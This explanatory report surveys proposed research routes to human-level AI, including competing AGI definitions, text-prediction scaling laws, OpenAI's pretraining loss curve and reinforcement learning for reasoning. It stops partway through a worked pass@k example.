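# Research routes to human-level AI and what each means for governance

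## What human-level AI means and which routes to it are proposed

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Most writers use the term interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yoshua Bengio noted in *The future of AI* (2025) that three of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have publicly made it their target.

Today's strongest AI systems are language models, neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. Researchers disagree about whether larger language models will reach human level or whether that will require a system that learns from something other than text. The answer matters to governments because some rules for advanced AI apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computation, which not every proposed route needs.

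### Four definitions

Some definitions of AGI are economic. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) defines it as systems "matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work". OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used a much cruder measure, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor guide to generality because a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

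Other definitions of human-level AI are based on abilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Bengio defines it as a system that is at least human level on all cognitive tasks. "All" is a much harder standard than "most", because a system with one persistent weakness fails it. Hassabis has also proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity. Kanchwala (2026) calls this the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

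Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive things that people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for systems that can also match exceptional feats, such as Einstein's.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. Its co-authors include both Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

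| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice and warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired. More fundamentally, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although psychologists have validated such tests on people, this cannot settle whether an adapted test item measures the same property in a machine.

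Definitions of human-level AI can classify the same system differently. Suppose a language model does most paid desk work as well as people do but retains nothing between jobs, so it rereads a long file of notes at the start of each task. It is AGI under the definition that Negele and colleagues use. It can score at most 90% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because rereading notes only uses working memory to make up for missing long-term storage. It would also fall short of minimal AGI, since people can typically remember last week's work.

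The scale also cannot register improvement beyond full marks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. This would not raise the score, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025.

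### How developers build today's systems

Development begins with pretraining. Engineers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network contains up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, and 0.9 gives about 0.11. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The average error on text held back from training is the pretraining loss. The network picks up grammar and facts without anyone programming them in, because they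 help it predict the next token.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn rewards more likely. At first the rewards came mostly from people rating the answers, but increasingly they come from automatic checks, such as running a software test or comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. An overview of the field, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

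The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model. Developers freeze the weights, and the model produces its answer one token at a time, processing all the text so far before each new token. It can write out long working before it answers, and it can search the web or run code, which lets it act as an agent over many steps. More computation at this stage often improves the answer. Inference doesn't change the weights, so whatever the model works out is lost afterwards unless the surrounding software saves notes.

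Systems built this way improved very quickly on paid work during 2026. The Remote Labor Index measures how often reviewers judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, and the index covers only self-contained jobs that clients can hand over remotely.

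### The proposed routes

A route is a research programme that its supporters propose as the way to human-level AI. Routes differ mainly in what the system learns from and how it learns.

The most direct proposal is to pretrain models to predict text using more data, parameters and computation. Its supporters can point to a long record of gains from this approach, and Transformer found little hard evidence that the gains are about to stop.

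A second programme trains language models to reason, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and lets them think for longer at inference. The leading laboratories already do this. To reach human-level AI, the approach would have to extend from code and mathematics to the rest of cognitive work, and its supporters think it will.

World models learn from video and action data to predict how a situation will change, including in response to what the system does. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to build them, and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs is working on them too.

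Supporters of learning from experience want a system to gain its knowledge by acting and observing the results, without imitating human data. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company with this aim.

The symbolic route combines neural networks with explicit concepts and rules that a program can inspect and rearrange. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs argues that a language model with fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but cannot produce truly new ideas without such a program.

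Researchers working on brain-like designs try to find the mechanisms that let people learn from very little data and run on very little power, and to build those mechanisms into machines. They may include inborn biases about what to attend to.

Finally, some people expect AI systems to do the research themselves. On this view, nobody has to guess the missing method because automated researchers will find it, possibly starting with language models and ending with something quite different.

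These programmes overlap in practice. Google DeepMind, for example, builds language models and world models at the same time. Their supporters differ mostly over four questions:

- Do language models already learn how the world works? If text prediction produces a usable model of cause and effect, the case for starting again from video and action is much weaker.
- Can they go beyond the human work in their training data? Silver and Cao both doubt that imitation is enough, though one would replace it with experience and the other would add symbolic structure.
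- Can they keep learning after training? Frozen weights are behind the zero for memory storage in the table above, and it is unclear whether better note-taking can make up for them.
- Can AI find the missing methods itself? If so, the other three questions matter less for whether human-level AI arrives, and more for what it will look like when it does.

### How expert opinion splits

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research with a survey of 475 people. Sceptics most often quote its finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory and causal reasoning among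 the gaps that the report's panel of 24 researchers saw in existing systems.

About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, against 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may well be a share of a smaller group than the full 475. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic methods, an older approach, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning.

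The question's wording limits the result more than the sample does. "Current approaches" could mean pretraining alone, or it could include the reasoning models that were just starting to spread in early 2025. Someone who expected AGI within five years from language models plus one new idea could have answered "very unlikely". Respondents also didn't share a definition of AGI. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI".

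The survey is also old for this field, since it predates the whole rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, and that expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had expected even less. Only the leaders of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the same people would say now, although Todd's results don't show that the 76% were wrong, because he scored the speed of progress and AAAI had asked whether a method would be sufficient.

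DeepMind's founders have recently been far more confident about timing. Hassabis said in 2026 that AGI would come within two to three years, Kanchwala reported. In November of that year, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Both men work for a company that is trying to build AGI, so they have inside knowledge but also an interest in the answer. Outside the laboratories, Negele and colleagues gave 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, as a plausible window in late 2025.

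People can expect AGI this soon and still have considerable doubt about how to build it. In a podcast interview that Transformer quotes, Hassabis gave a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. A person can hold that view, expect AGI by 2029, and still agree with the AAAI majority about scaling alone.

### Those who reject the target

Some researchers think AGI is the wrong goal. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that pursuing AGI makes it harder for research communities to set productive goals and to separate hype from reality. This objection is about how a field should choose its problems, and it would apply even if AGI were close.

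LeCun objects to the word "general", and argued in a public exchange with Hassabis in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general because people cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes, and a brain can carry out only a tiny fraction of these. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are general in the sense that they can in principle learn a vast range of things. LeCun agreed that the dispute was largely about vocabulary. His objection therefore does not rule out human-level AI as a goal, and his own company is pursuing it by another route.

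The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a more radical claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They set out to prove that no feasible method can create human-like cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer with idealised access to samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer must find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves like a human more often than chance by some meaningful margin. They argue that this task is intractable, meaning the resources it needs grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could supply them.

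The proof works by reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a machine able to learn human-like behaviour efficiently could also efficiently solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists regard as intractable, so no such machine can exist. The problem provides strings of bits with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which is true.

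Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in that step. The informal argument is about data from human behaviour, but the proof needs a machine that can learn from *any* data that a computer can efficiently generate. Human behaviour is a small and highly structured part of that space; a person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Without this distinction, the proof would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics still holds if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, yet neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey is intractable.

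Defenders of Van Rooij's theorem could answer that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is small. People use pen and paper for long procedures, and if the written steps are in the data, the learning problem may become easier. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, and it would have to show that no learning method is well suited to that structure. Nobody has supplied either, so the theorem does not rule out any of the routes. Guerzhoy also says that human behaviour might have the kind of structure that machines can learn efficiently, but that no theorem guarantees it.

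## The case for predicting text at larger scale

The most direct route to human-level AI is to continue training models to predict text, but at larger scale. Supporters argue that a system can predict vast and varied data well only if it has learned the structure behind the data. On this view, a model will become more intelligent as its predictions improve.

The current statement of this position is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques, which from a distance look like a collection of methods for separate abilities, only harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He also proposes that developers agree on limits to how well their models may predict. The essay appeared two days after news of the Riemann hypothesis proof and was at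 least partly a response to it, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*.

An older source for the same attitude is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use ever more computation then overtook those programs. The essay does not single out text, and Sutton has since become a critic of language models who favours learning from experience. It therefore supports large-scale learning in general more than it supports text prediction.

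### Why prediction is compression

A good predictor can shrink a file. If a sender and a receiver have the same language model, both can run it before each token and get the same probabilities for what comes next. The sender then needs to transmit only enough information to identify the actual token, which is about −log₂ *p* bits if the model gave it probability *p*. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The length of the message is the total number of bits for all its tokens, so a model with a lower average error produces a shorter file.

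Compression works by exploiting regularities. A training text might contain many multiplications such as 347 × 28 = 9,716. There are 81,000 ways to multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit one, and a model that only memorised those it had seen would fail on the rest. A model that had learned to multiply would predict all of them, and the procedure takes much less space than a list of answers. Supporters think the same holds for chemistry, law or the plot of a novel, because the process that produced a text is usually the most compact guide to how it continues.

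The weak point of the compression argument is its supporters' frequent claim that training "forces" a model to learn real structure. Training favours anything that lowers the error, including shortcuts. A model can predict the last digit of the multiplication above using only the rule that a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 8 ends in 6. The argument gives a good reason to expect that a model that predicts new text well has learned some real structure, but it cannot show how much a given model has learned.

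### Loss and perplexity

The pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln *p* over a test text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", then gives "like" 0.50 and "chocolate" 0.05. The values of −ln *p* are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, the loss, is 2.00.

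Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 7.4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10, the loss would fall to 1.77 and the perplexity to 5.8. Researchers often plot the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate loss to the size of a model and the amount of data. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted

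L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third the penalty for having finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should split extra computation about evenly, so that ten times the compute buys √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

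| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss of 1.94 by only about 0.07, but most of that loss is unpredictability that no model could remove. The part that a better model can remove falls by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175.

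The loss also averages over tokens that vary widely in difficulty. Most are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase, but predicting a few requires understanding the passage. Suppose that the whole improvement fell on one token in every hundred. The loss on those tokens would drop by 7.2, enough to raise the probability of the right answer from 0.0005 to about 0.67, while the average loss would drop by only 0.072. Real improvements are spread over more tokens.

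Small gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. If an agent can't correct its mistakes and gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes a 100-step task about 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 37% of the time.

The constants are specific to the text and training methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Other data and better methods give different constants, so this formula can't reliably predict the loss of a 2026 model.

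### OpenAI's loss curve

Developers rarely publish their losses. Pachocki's essay gave the losses of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had held back from training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the numbers two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines with a break between them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. On these lines, it fell more in the nine months after the break (about 0.12) than in all the time between GPT-3.5 and the break (less than 0.09).

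The exact ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The curve's shape is harder to explain than its steepness, and at least some of that shape may come from how OpenAI measured.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised this worry, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports. The blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that the shape is an artefact but grants that it could be, since OpenAI admits that its test text is small. He also points to a possible problem with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens each carry more information, so the average error per token can rise even when the model is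 no worse. For example, if a file has a total error of 200, the loss is 0.80 when the old tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens and 0.83 when a new one splits it into 240. That difference is larger than a year of progress on the earlier trend, so an uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden real gains in the flat years. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

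Ord also criticizes the use of code as the test text. Developers have put more code into recent training data, so newer models might have become better at predicting code in particular. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides an indirect check on 19 reasoning models with public weights. Ivanov measured the loss of the underlying pretrained models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for tokenizer differences. The three measures agreed closely, but they agreed less well on some individual datasets, and OpenAI's curve uses only one dataset.

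Anthropic's figures are better evidence of a real change. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up was less marked than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, and only roughly.

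Even if the acceleration is real, it could be temporary. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already accounts for most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could apply all of that work together and quickly train larger models on computing capacity it had not yet used. On this account, the loss caught up with where steady progress would have put it, and the rate of improvement should drop again. A more lasting cause would be AI systems speeding up the research itself. The loss would fall sharply in 2026 under either explanation, so the curve alone cannot distinguish them that year. In 2027, the fall should slow if gw is right and stay fast if AI is speeding up research.

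### The flat years

The earlier part of the curve fits poorly with the view that prediction drives progress. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company's models improved enormously over the same period. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress across the industry sped up on three of four capability measures with the arrival of reasoning models.

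Supporters can reply that OpenAI had mostly stopped scaling up its models. The scaling law predicts that loss falls when developers add parameters and data, so the flat stretch is poor evidence that the law had failed. The clearest exception to the flat stretch is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did make larger. Its loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a much later model.

It does count against the stronger claim that lower loss is the only source of progress. Raschka argues more plausibly that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model use it, and the surrounding software applies it to tasks. This also fits Ivanov's finding that the public models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 6.9 points a year at an unchanged loss, roughly half the rate at which the best public models were improving. So lower loss and other improvements each contributed a good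 deal of the progress.

The mismatch also occurs in reverse. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching change in trend. On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Capability test scores depend on both skills, while loss measures only the first. If the balance between the two varied across OpenAI's successive models, the trends in loss and test scores could change at different times. If this explanation is right, loss is a poor measure of overall intelligence, though a good measure of one part of it. METR presented it as a hypothesis in a research note that had received less review than its full reports.

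### Limits on human-written data

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows why supporters worry about running out of text. If Chinchilla's developers had been limited to 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty would have stayed at 0.163 however large they made the model. Even an infinitely large model would have had a loss of 1.85, barely better than the 1.86 they could reach with ten times Chinchilla's compute by increasing data and parameters together.

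Data has also been important in practice. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a typical public training method and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 method cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so a developer could get most of one without the other.

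The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers used trained classifiers to pick the text most likely to improve a model. Neither step is easy to repeat, because people are not producing new text on that scale and filtering can improve a fixed body of text only up to a limit.

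Patel and Han are rightly cautious about applying their result to the largest models. Their biggest runs used 10^19 operations, about 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a great deal from carefully selected text, whereas a large model can train on mediocre text and still learn from the useful parts. Many better methods also made it possible to train very large models without the process breaking down, an effect the experiment could not capture.

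The main hope for getting past the limit is synthetic data, text that AI systems write to train other AI systems. Developers already use it widely. Patel and Han did not test it. They say pretraining progress would stall if the gains from synthetic data turned out to be small, though they see no particular reason to expect small gains. Losses published by OpenAI and Anthropic show that neither company's progress had stalled by late 2026, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from synthetic text or how much more improvement is to come.

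### Power and cost

Even with enough data, halving the removable part of the loss in the table above, from 0.247 to 0.124, takes 100 times the compute, and halving it again takes a further increase of more than 100 times. If a training run draws 20 megawatts, a run 100 times as large on the same chips over the same number of days draws 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. A developer can spread the work over more time or wait for more efficient chips, but physical growth of this size cannot be repeated many times.

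Supporters answer that progress does not have to come from compute alone. Patel and Han measured gains from better data and methods in small models. If multiplied together, those gains amount to the same performance for about 44 times less compute over six years. Power and money therefore seem to limit this route less strictly than the formula suggests. But if much of the progress comes from better data and methods, the route depends on researchers continuing to find improvements, and making models larger is not enough.

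### Which abilities appear at which loss

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but people care about what the model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, responded to OpenAI's chart by pointing out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Test scores are hard to predict from loss partly because of how tests work. On a multiple-choice question, a model's score depends on whether it gives the right option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. Better prediction can raise the probability of a tempting wrong answer as well as the right one, so a smooth fall in loss can produce an irregular change in the score. On tasks with many steps, a model may also fail almost every time until its reliability on each step passes some level, and then improve quickly.

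Average performance is much easier to predict than any single ability. Across many models and benchmarks, models that compress text better have higher average scores, and the relationship is close to linear over the range researchers have tested. Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer can therefore have good reason to expect the next model to be better overall without knowing whether it will be able to run a laboratory or find a serious flaw in an operating system.

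No version of the formula gives the loss at which a system would match people across most cognitive work. Most abilities probably don't depend on eliminating the last bit of removable loss, because reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity have already advanced with quite modest falls in loss. If the decisive abilities did depend on it, no developer could supply the compute. On the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, getting within 0.01 of the floor would take more than two billion times what Chinchilla used. For some of the remaining gaps, loss may be the wrong measure. A model with frozen weights and a lower loss predicts its next job better than its predecessor did, but it still retains nothing from the job afterwards.

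## The case for training language models to reason

People who expect language models to reach human level by learning to reason credit reinforcement learning for OpenAI's progress in the years when its pretraining loss was flat. They think pretraining had already given the models most of the knowledge they needed, but the models used it badly because they answered straight away. Reinforcement learning then trained them to work in steps, check their results, abandon approaches that fail and use tools such as a program that runs code. Supporters regard this as general problem-solving skill, and expect it to extend beyond mathematics and programming as developers train models on more kinds of task.

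Working in steps helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to give the product of 347 × 28 immediately, it must do all the computation while producing the few tokens of the answer. If it first writes 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, each step is easy, and both results are in the text when it adds them to get 9,716.

### How the training works

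Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, but 66 numbers are multiples of both. The answer is therefore 467, and a careless count that includes those 66 twice gives 533. Training on this question has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers, say eight, each with its full working. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
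2. A program compares each final answer with 467 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It ignores the working.
3. The program computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the group's average.
4. An update to the weights makes every token in the attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for the advantage in GRPO, a widely used version of the method:

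advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven were right, each right answer would have an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one would have −2.65. The update is therefore strongest for rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. Many versions cap how far one update can shift the probabilities, so a single lucky group can't change the model much.

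Nobody has to show the model how to reason. In one correct attempt, the model might have first reached 533, then tried the same method on the numbers from 1 to 15, got 8 where a direct count gives 7, and so found the mistake. The update makes every token in that attempt more likely, including those in the check. If the model wrote a short program to count the numbers in another correct attempt, the update also makes it more likely to use code. Lucky guesses and useless steps that preceded a right answer are reinforced too, but they help less consistently, so over many thousands of problems the useful habits should come to dominate.

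The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight of its answers are wrong, because the average reward is then 0 and so is every advantage. Developers therefore need problems that the model already solves some of the time, which matters for the argument over the method's limits.

### Paying for longer thinking

When a model can reason at length, its owner has a second way to improve its performance, by using more computation on each answer. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the gain from this extra computation from the direct effect of training. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed to be its starting point. He estimated how much better the reasoning model would do with the same number of tokens, then attributed the rest of its lead to longer output.

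| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points |

The longer thinking took up to 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems, and the owner pays for those tokens every time the model answers. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so if using ten times the tokens adds ten points, gaining another ten takes a hundred times the original number.

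Training still mattered under Ord's split, because the earlier model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord says that training taught the model how to use long reasoning. His comparison also covers only one pair of models from one company. Two researchers at Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. They counted everything the reasoning model gained with its thinking mode off as an effect of training, but Ord points out that even in that mode it wrote about twice as much as the earlier model.

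Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. In September 2026, OpenAI used this approach on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the solution. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents took about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote some 130 billion tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, that many tokens would cost about $6.5 million, but OpenAI used an unreleased model whose real cost is unknown.

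Spending this much makes sense for a proof, which somebody has to find only once, but much less sense for ordinary office work, where the cost recurs with every job. A system that could match a lawyer only at a cost of $10,000 per letter would have human-level ability but little effect on legal work. It could also fall outside rules that count only the computation used in training.

### How much progress sped up

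Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated by fitting different curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. On three of the measures, the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The three measures were Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

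Epoch AI estimates that scores on the general index have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a fairly direct comparison. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, R1, a reasoning model built from the same pretrained base. V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140, a gain about as large as a year's progress among models that do not reason.

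The timing alone can't show that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, because developers also began spending much more on inference during the same few months. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models working on these problems get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

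Part of the speed-up may be temporary. Ord notes that reinforcement learning began as such a small share of training that developers could multiply it by 10 or even 100 before doubling their total compute. Suppose it started at 1% of pretraining compute. A hundredfold increase would make the two equal and roughly double the total. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5, so from then on reinforcement learning could grow quickly only if total compute did too. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much each increase improves a model, since successive public models differ in many other ways.

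### Whether training adds ability or sharpens it

The acceleration could mean that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, or only that it makes them use abilities from pretraining more reliably. In the second case, training models to reason cannot take them beyond the abilities they gained in pretraining.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's *k* attempts is right. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt but 92% for 256.

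Training can therefore raise one score and lower the other. In this invented example, a test consists of two problems:

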